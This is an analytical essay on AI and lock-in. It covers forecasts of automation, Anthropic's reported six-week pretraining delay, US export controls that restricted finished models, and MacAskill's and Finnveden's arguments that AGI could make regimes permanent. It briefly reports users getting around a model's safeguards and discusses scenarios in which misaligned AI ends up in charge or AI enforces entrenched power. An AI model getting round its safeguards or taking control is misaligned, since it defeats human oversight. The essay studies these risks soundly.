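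Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that forecasts of AI's effects often include only feedback that reinforces the trend and leave out how people would react against it, by organising, striking or voting. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through. He also stresses that people act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. The belief that advanced AI is inevitable could similarly help bring it about, since an engineer who is sure somebody else will build it has less reason to refuse a job building it.

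### Tools for workers or replacements for them

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, but a company could build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. The argument is persuasive for tasks where nobody minds who does the work, but less so where customers want a person or the law requires someone to take responsibility.

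Drago thinks tools that assist people could stay competitive for a long time. They have more potential customers than systems that replace whole workforces, so their makers might learn faster and cut costs sooner, as solar manufacturers did. He also thinks this opportunity is limited in time, because ordinary people can pay for such tools only while they have incomes. If automation takes too many of their jobs, the market could shrink until it is no longer worth serving. The feedback in this path-dependence argument is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

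The difficulty is that the same model can often both assist workers and automate their work. A system that helps a programmer today can replace one after a few improvements, so the money and experience gained from assisting tools also help develop automation. Drago wrote in 2025, when many people thought AI agents were still clumsy. In June 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produced most of the code at the major AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells its Claude models to programmers.

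Full automation would still leave open who benefits. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages fall below what people need to survive at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize's founders nevertheless expect most people to prosper, because governments already redistribute income on a large scale. That outcome depends on taxes, welfare programmes and property rights. The history of the telephone doesn't imply that these will last, so even if the determinists are right, who benefits depends a great deal on policy and law.

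### Speeding up protection

If people can't stop a dangerous technology, they may still be able to change which technologies arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 as *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Drago argues that nothing in nature requires tools for cyberattacks to come before tools for cyberdefence.

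Suppose a danger is due in $D$ years and the protection against it in $P$ years. If $D = 4$ and $P = 6$, people are exposed for two years. Extra funding brings the protection forward by $x$ years, but some of what researchers learn also helps the danger, and brings it forward by $sx$. The period of exposure is then

$$(P - D) - (1-s)\,x.$$

With no spillover ($s = 0$), bringing protection forward by two years closes the gap. With $s = 0.5$, protection must be brought forward by four years, and with $s$ above 1, the extra funding widens the gap.

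Spillover is the most serious objection to the proposal, and it is common in AI. A tool that finds weaknesses in computer systems, for example, helps whoever uses it first, whether attacker or defender. In June 2026, the US government restricted a new Anthropic model because of reports that users could get around its safeguards and have it do forbidden cybersecurity work. Anthropic replied that people who defend computer systems routinely use the same capability, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

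Other objections are that nobody can reliably predict which research will be protective, and that a company can call almost any project "safety". Some defences also have to wait until the dangerous system exists, because engineers can't test them before then. These are reasons to favour work that does little to improve AI in general, such as securing data centres or stockpiling protective equipment.

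In the formula, a two-year pause in all research delays both dates by two years, so the exposure stays the same. A pause helps only if protective work continues in the meantime or if society needs the time for something other than research.

### What a six-week delay achieves

By mid-2026 many people in the AI industry wanted to be able to slow down. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter (printed in full in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together. In September Amodei proposed that the industry slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. According to Alberto, President Trump refused, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an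 attempt to preserve American dominance.

The southern railways faced a similar problem with their gauge and solved it in two days. But each could see whether its neighbours had moved their rails, and none gained by staying behind. An AI company might gain a great deal by continuing in secret while others paused. This is why Amodei also proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the same access as employees.

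*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, says that Anthropic delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's *alignment*, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes the delay as very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

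The next day, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. A postponement of two to three days is equivalent to stopping about 6% of all progress for six weeks.

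Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these estimates, assuming that the waits apply throughout the coming acceleration:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
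| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A two-week wait therefore achieves several times as much as the six-week delay. The company can make up most of the time lost to a single delay, but the wait applies to every new model and slows the feedback by which AI helps build better AI. This makes sense, since permanently changing the odds in an urn would also have more effect than removing one ball.

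These forecasts come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and the AI Futures Project campaigns for a much longer slowdown. But even if the estimate for the delay were five times too low, dangerous capabilities would arrive only about two weeks later.

Counting days of delay also measures only part of what steering can achieve. Amodei compares the fatalistic view of AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the odds depend on how carefully developers build. Six weeks of work that prevents a rival from stealing a model's weights could greatly affect who controls the technology while hardly changing when it arrives.

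Outsiders can't check much of Anthropic's account of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in October, in the documents for its stock market listing. The article still takes the view that there was some change to the schedule, because false statements to investors carry legal risk.

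Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They should have fallen if every sign of restraint hurt a company's competitive position. But the rise is only weak evidence that restraint costs a company little, because investors already knew about the delay and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

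### How long a leader can wait

A leader that slows down alone eventually loses its lead. According to WPXI, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

How long the leader can wait depends on how much its followers learn from it. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, which is called *distillation*, or steal methods and weights. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would therefore slow China too. Let $L$ be the leader's advantage in months, and suppose that each month of delay by the leader also holds the followers back by a fraction $\theta$ of a month. The leader can afford a delay of up to

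$$\frac{L}{1-\theta}.$$

A developer with a six-month lead can delay for six months before its followers catch up if they are independent of it, and for a year if half of the delay passes on to them. If 90% passes on ($\theta = 0.9$), it can delay for five years. Nobody knows the true value of $\theta$, and it would probably fall during a long delay, because followers with nothing left to copy would do more research of their own.

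This is one reason why people who agree that advanced AI is coming disagree about what to do, mainly about when it should be built and under whose rules. Lifland thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years, much longer than any American lead, so he wants to stop research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project have proposed delaying *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they believe that people can slow its arrival but not prevent it. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

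### What governments can do to a finished model

Governments have shown much more control over who can use a model than over whether anyone builds one. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic block all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

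The department relented after 19 days. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. By the end of June, OpenAI was also waiting for government approval to release GPT-5.6. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as evidence that the policy extended beyond one company. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes the result as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

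In an afternoon, the United States restricted access to finished models from Anthropic, one of its own leading companies. This is strong evidence against the idea that no government can impose rules on a technology that offers a large competitive advantage. It isn't evidence that the government could stop the technology, because the order didn't stop Anthropic from developing its next models. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers under its control. If the company had published the weights, other people could have kept running the models on their own computers.

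Publishing a model's weights is therefore irreversible, while a developer that keeps them closed can still publish them later. Collingridge's advice to favour correctable decisions would count against publication when a model's dangers are still unclear. But keeping weights closed leaves more of the power with a few companies and whoever can give them orders.

### Whether the rules themselves are becoming hard to change

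Some details of AI law have already lasted longer than the rules that introduced them. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that September California used the same number to define which models its law SB 53 covers. Lawmakers may have reused the number because it was still useful, or because they and the companies already knew it. Training methods have changed a lot since 2023, so the best threshold has probably changed at least a little.

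The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in 2026, would carry more of this framework into federal law. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, it adopts the main elements of SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, including published safety plans, incident reports and definitions of catastrophic risk. David's point about interlocking rules applies here. Once companies have built their reporting around a set of definitions, and regulators and courts have interpreted them, changing one definition means revising everything that depends on it.

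The copying of early rules is evidence that they influence later ones, but not yet evidence of lock-in. Few companies have to comply, their systems for doing so are new, and lawmakers are still rewriting the rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of its AI law by up to 16 months, before those parts had taken effect.

Older institutions may constrain AI policy more than any rules written for AI. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. If the government decided these models were too dangerous, it would have to respond within the limits of those rulings or wait for the Court to change its mind.

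The June controls have the opposite weakness, because the next president could drop them in a day. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath 2026) describes the executive order as resting on broad presidential discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. But anyone other than a president may find such an arrangement very hard to change. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted in October that the administration still hadn't published the framework, so it was unclear even which models it covered. Without seeing the criteria, companies can't appeal against them and voters can't ask for better ones.

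The Atlantic Council wants Congress to write public criteria into law and make emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government produces new evidence. An expiry date reverses the usual advantage of an existing rule, because the rule's supporters have to make their case again. SB 53 takes a milder approach by requiring a state agency to review the law's definitions every year. The FRONTIER Act would permanently stop states from making their own rules in the areas it covers. Companies would then have one set of rules instead of fifty, but if the federal definitions were poor, no state could try better ones.

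## Judging whether AI could make a lock-in permanent

Castaldi and Dosi say that lock-ins are seldom absolute. The southern railways' 5-foot gauge and the centrally planned economies looked entrenched, yet both disappeared within a few years. But the people who ran them couldn't live forever, choose what their successors would believe, or stop outsiders from inventing something better, and advanced AI might remove those limits.

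In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a human mind can do, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They leave open whether anyone would want to build them. The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he says he thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will shape civilisation for as long as it lasts.

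### A different meaning of lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of society locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The result doesn't have to be inferior, and society can keep changing. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after someone builds superintelligence. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still affect how good the distant future is.

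Economists define lock-in differently, by whether a process can leave its present state. A town that changes standard about once in a thousand years is locked in for most practical purposes, but its long-run odds are still 50–50, so it is not locked in under the newer definition. The basic urn is the reverse case. After 100 draws, 70 of them red, the final share of red will very probably be between 60% and 79%. Uncertainty has fallen a lot, even though nothing would restore the share after a disturbance.

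MacAskill mostly avoids the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can escape, whereas a dictator might be able to relax the rules at any time but never want to. He prefers *persistent path dependence*, meaning effects that could easily have been different, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and predictably change its expected value. *What is lock-in* quotes a later definition from Finnveden, under which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, use "AI lock-in" for people's growing dependence on AI and the resulting loss of skills.

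MacAskill addresses the objection that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long periods. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) examines the related worry that very long-run effects may be nearly impossible to predict. People who raise these objections often make an exception for human extinction, which is plainly permanent. MacAskill replies that even extinction mostly affects *who* lives in our part of the universe. He puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than half, and the chance that aliens would settle here if no species did at about half. On these estimates, preventing human extinction would raise the chance that anybody lives here at all by only about a quarter as much as it seems to.

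### How AI could hold a society in place

Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to enforce a constitution forever. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, give it authority over automated police and armed forces, and store copies of it in many places. It could also restart the original copy from time to time to check whether later versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify how the other's AI systems would behave.

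The plan works only if developers can align AI reliably, which they can't yet do. Finnveden and colleagues think developers could with enough time and effort. They expect misaligned AI to end up in charge if developers never manage it but keep building more capable systems, so failure to align AI wouldn't restore ordinary politics.

AI could also help particular people and their values last. Death has always limited how long anyone can rule, but a digital mind doesn't age. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into every member of the Politburo, the police and the army. Rulers who did die could design successors, human or artificial, to share their values. People might also learn to edit their own beliefs in ways they wouldn't later want to undo, for example by giving themselves the wish to obey a religious teacher and to keep that wish.

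Other changes would reduce disruption. At *technological maturity*, society would have discovered essentially everything it could, so no new invention would upset the existing order. A single dominant power would have no serious rivals. Even without a dominant power, the balance of power could stop changing under *defence dominance*, in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. Forethought's *Better Futures*, which reprints MacAskill's essay with notes, argues that star systems may be defensible indefinitely, unlike castles and trenches, which gave defenders only a temporary advantage. An attacker would have to move its forces across many light-years, probably in plain view, so whoever claimed a star system first might keep it.

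### What would happen to the ways out

MacAskill doesn't discuss Castaldi and Dosi's six forces for escaping a lock-in, and Castaldi and Dosi wrote long before his essay. The comparison below is therefore this report's own inference from the two lists.

| Force | What would weaken it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion and imports | A single world power, or defence dominance | Foreign ideas, which can spread without conquest |
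| Incomplete social adaptation | Successors designed to approve of the system, and people who edit their own preferences | People born earlier who refuse to change |
| Deviant behaviour that spreads | Automated surveillance and policing | Disagreement within the ruling group |
| Heterogeneity | Concentrated power, and officials who are copies of one mind | Separate countries or star systems |
| Selection on several criteria | Better forecasting and planning | Conflicts between goals that the founders never considered |
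| New technological paradigms | Technological maturity, or a ban on research | Whatever people haven't yet discovered |

Designed successors would almost eliminate sudden revolt as a way out of lock-in. Such revolts draw on hidden opposition, and successors who sincerely approved of the regime would have none. MacAskill points out that such a dictatorship wouldn't even need to watch its citizens.

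Technological maturity would end new paradigms just as thoroughly, but until society reached it, AI would make them a stronger force against lock-in, because decades of inventions could arrive within a few years. A government would have to survive the most disruptive period in history before new paradigms stopped threatening it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* suggests that those in power could avoid this period by banning new technology.

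Defence dominance would protect a bad regime from invasion, but it would also protect that regime's neighbours and so preserve variety. Castaldi and Dosi don't list the replacement of one generation by the next as a separate force, but immortality would weaken several of the forces they do list, because new generations supply many of the people who think differently.

Selection on several criteria looks hardest to eliminate. A fixed constitution has to keep the peace, manage the economy and satisfy its founders' values in situations they never imagined, and these aims may conflict. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a cautious institution could avoid hard cases by settling for imperfect but safe answers. It could even stop philosophical and technological progress, but if it did so too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

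Eliminating most of the forces that could end a lock-in wouldn't make it permanent. Suppose that each of the six forces, acting alone, would end a lock-in about once in 600 years. Together they would end it about once in 100 years. Eliminating five of them would extend that to 600 years, which is a long time in politics but a tiny fraction of the life of a civilisation that might last millions of years. Some of the forces work without anyone intending it, so a permanent regime would have to prevent accidents as well as rebellions.

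### Turning ten years into forever

A government could become permanent even if it lacks the means to last forever when it takes power. MacAskill imagines a world government that will very probably survive for 10 years, uses that time to make another 20 very likely, uses those to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If he is right, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

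Whether such a chain eventually breaks depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. In the invented examples below, each chance applies if all the earlier extensions succeeded.

| Chance that each extension succeeds | Chance that the first ten succeed | Chance that an endless series succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 35% | 0 |
| 99% every time | 90% | 0 |
| 90%, 95%, 96.7%, 97.5% and so on (a risk of 10% divided by 1, 2, 3, 4…) | 74% | 0 |
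| 90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on | 89% | 89% |

Making each extension very likely is therefore not enough. A note in *Better Futures* gives the general condition. If $h(t)$ is the risk per year of losing power at time $t$, the chance of lasting until time $T$ is

$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right).$$

The government has some chance of lasting forever only if the integral stays finite as $T$ grows, which requires the risk per year to fall faster than $1/t$. If each extension is twice as long as the last and always has a 90% chance of success, the risk per year falls only in proportion to $1/t$, so the government eventually loses power. In the third row, with the same doubling, the risk falls slightly faster than $1/t$ but the government still eventually loses power, so falling faster than $1/t$ is necessary but not sufficient.

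But an effect can matter enormously without lasting forever. If it can be extended by 10 years, then 20, then 40 and so on, 17 successful extensions in a row would make it last 1.3 million years. If each extension has a 90% chance of success, the chance of this is 17%. The chance of 27 successes, enough for 1.3 billion years, is still 6%. MacAskill's definition requires only that an effect last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, so his argument can hold even if nothing is permanent.

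A regime in the last row has an 11% chance of ever failing, and 10 percentage points of that come from the first extension. If the first extension had only a 50% chance of succeeding, the whole endless series would succeed 49% of the time. The early years would also bring the fastest technological change, when plans are most likely to go wrong, so they would be the best time to prevent a lasting lock-in.

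The age of existing regimes is weak evidence about whether rulers get better at surviving. Suppose half of all regimes have a 50% chance of surviving each decade and the other half have a 99% chance. After ten decades, almost every surviving regime is from the 99% group, even though none of them has become better at surviving.

MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have achieved escape velocity. Their liberal values have lasted for about 250 years in modified form, and could last much longer if the United States leads in AI and builds institutions around those values. But the original Constitution also protected slavery, and an AI that enforced the founders' intentions might have kept that protection in place. The Constitution's better ideals survived partly because later generations could amend it.

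### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. He bases this on his own judgement rather than a model. He starts from the high probability of AGI, which the forecasting site Metaculus put at 77% by 2045 when he wrote. He expects rapid progress to put one country or alliance far ahead, and its leaders to introduce surveillance and other controls to get through the upheaval. Much longer lives would then give those leaders a selfish reason to keep their power.

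He also cites rulers who tried to eliminate rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. These cases are strong evidence that people in power often try to entrench their values, but weaker evidence that they succeed, since Mary's attempt ended soon after her death.

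A standard identity in statistics clarifies what the estimate means. If $V$ is the value of the future and $I$ is everything that happens this century, then

$$\text{Var}(V) = E[\text{Var}(V \mid I)] + \text{Var}(E[V \mid I]).$$

If the fall is one-third, the first term on the right is two-thirds of the total. The other third is the variation in how good we would expect the future to be once we knew how the century had gone.

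The first draw from the basic urn happens to have exactly this effect, reducing the variance of red's final share from 1/12 to 1/18. If the first ball is red, red's expected share rises from one-half to two-thirds, but red still has a one-in-four chance of ending up in the minority. On MacAskill's estimate, this century would be very important but would still leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

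*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that the effects could last, but objects that MacAskill gives no evidence that they would predictably change the future's expected value. Narrowing the range of possible futures might leave their average value about the same. The identity partly answers this, because expected variance can't fall unless the future's expected value is higher after some outcomes of the century than after others. But people can't steer unless they know beforehand which outcomes are better. The essay's example is immortality, which might entrench rulers' mistakes or give rulers more time to learn from them. If nobody can say which is more likely, people can't predictably improve the future by hastening or delaying immortality.

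MacAskill's case against dictatorship is stronger. He argues that the people most likely to seize control of the world are unusually cruel and self-absorbed, and that a dictator never has to listen to criticism. This gives us a reason to oppose a global dictatorship now, even if we don't know what a particular dictator would do.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of the argument, from MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He says that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values change. Software doesn't die of old age, but it also changes and decays. He adds that immortality doesn't help anyone take over the world, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. MacAskill's argument therefore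 needs a power that somehow keeps its values fixed and also defeats everyone else. Hanson thinks the only scenario in the book that could produce such a power is a sudden leap by a single AI system, which he considers unlikely.

Finnveden and colleagues have a good answer to the part about values. Organisations change partly because new people join them, but an AI institution could restart its original members whenever it faced an important decision. It could also ask many copies and follow the majority. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10% chance of drifting, a majority will drift in only about one in 3,400 decisions.

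Voting doesn't help if all the copies share the same flaw. Wei Dai, commenting on *AGI and Lock-In*, imagines a civilisation devoted to maximising happiness. One of its AI systems finds an argument that seems convincing for a new kind of mind that is twice as efficient at being happy. The argument exploits an error in reasoning that every AI in the civilisation shares, so they all accept it and start producing something other than happiness. Finnveden broadly agreed that this could happen to any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values, though such a civilisation could reduce the risk by repeating its reasoning under many different conditions.

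This objection shows how an institution could lose its values while keeping its power. It could then go on excluding every alternative, so the loss of its values would not necessarily end the lock-in.

The dispute about a takeover depends mostly on how fast AI improves. A leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. MacAskill expects growth fast enough for a small lead to become decisive, and the leader could be a single AI, a country or an alliance. Slower growth would favour Hanson's view that competition will continue. Hanson adds that any ruler of Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, which still leaves time for an extremely long lock-in.

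Other critics question whether societies harden at all. MacAskill's book compares society to molten glass that may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious that society is malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that history moves from an early malleable period to a later rigid one. The 2025 essay relies less on historical precedent. There MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that civilisation has always been in flux, but compares it to a roulette ball, which moves wildly until it settles.

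Readers of his summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, objected that designing new minds would speed up change, much as faster evolution would. One expected those who locked in their values to lose to those who could still adapt. That is likely in open competition, but not if one power already controls everyone else or if no one can conquer anyone else. Another reader argued that a civilisation spread over many star systems couldn't communicate fast enough to stay uniform. Distance could therefore preserve the original division of territory while values drifted apart within it.

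A comment on the same summary at the Effective Altruism Forum makes a simpler case for MacAskill's conclusion. Changes in technology, the economy and population cause much of the change in institutions, and all three should slow down after a burst of rapid growth. This is a good reason to expect institutions to change more slowly, but not to expect them to stop changing, because people who hide their opposition to a regime can still turn against it when technology isn't changing.

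A transition from humans to AI as the main force in events could matter even if nothing ever becomes permanent. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky argues that it would still be important if billions of years of unpredictable developments followed.

### Keeping options open

If nobody yet knows which rules would be best for a world with advanced AI, lawmakers could make new rules expire. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, proposes that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people vote to renew them, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The period could also depend on how much computing AI systems had done, since they might get through centuries' worth of argument in a year.

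Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. According to Forethought, other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first agreements were temporary. This shows that expiry dates can help an agreement start. However, satellites gave Intelsat's members much less reason to keep their power than AGI would give those who controlled it.

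The essay also suggests delaying decisions about space, for instance by requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources outside the solar system. Such a rule could be written to take effect only after an agreed trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined these ideas in depth and that many may turn out to be misguided or harmful.

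MacAskill (2025) also thinks the logic of escape velocity can work for good. In an example from *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, the leading country pauses AI development for a month, uses the month to decide whether it needs longer, and extends the pause if it does. A world convention could likewise write a constitution that lasted one year and then renegotiate it. Short steps are easier to agree to than a pause of several decades, and people would know more each time they decided.

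But a series of renewals can itself become a lock-in. Jacob Watts, commenting on *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, observed that successively longer constitutions would bind the world for longer and longer, whether or not anyone was thinking harder. Another commenter warned that people who want faster progress might refuse even a one-month pause if its supporters said openly that it could become a very long one.

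MacAskill's book describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to limit competition between nations and protect a long period of reflection could also impose its own values. MacAskill's later proposals partly address this by spreading power among several countries and companies, though a single international AI project would still concentrate it.

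Expiry dates offer little protection if renewal is almost certain. A law that comes up for renewal every 20 years lasts an average of 40 years if each vote has a 50% chance of renewing it, 400 years if the chance is 95%, and 20,000 years if it is 99.9%. For expiry dates to work, opponents therefore need a real chance of winning the vote, which they won't have if the people in power run it or design the voters.

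They also shouldn't have that chance on every question. If a ban on a dangerous weapon has a 95% chance of renewal at each vote, it has only a 60% chance of surviving ten votes, and one lapse could allow a catastrophe. MacAskill recommends temporary commitments mainly where people don't yet know what the right decision is. His examples are the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space, and the control of any national or international project to build AGI.
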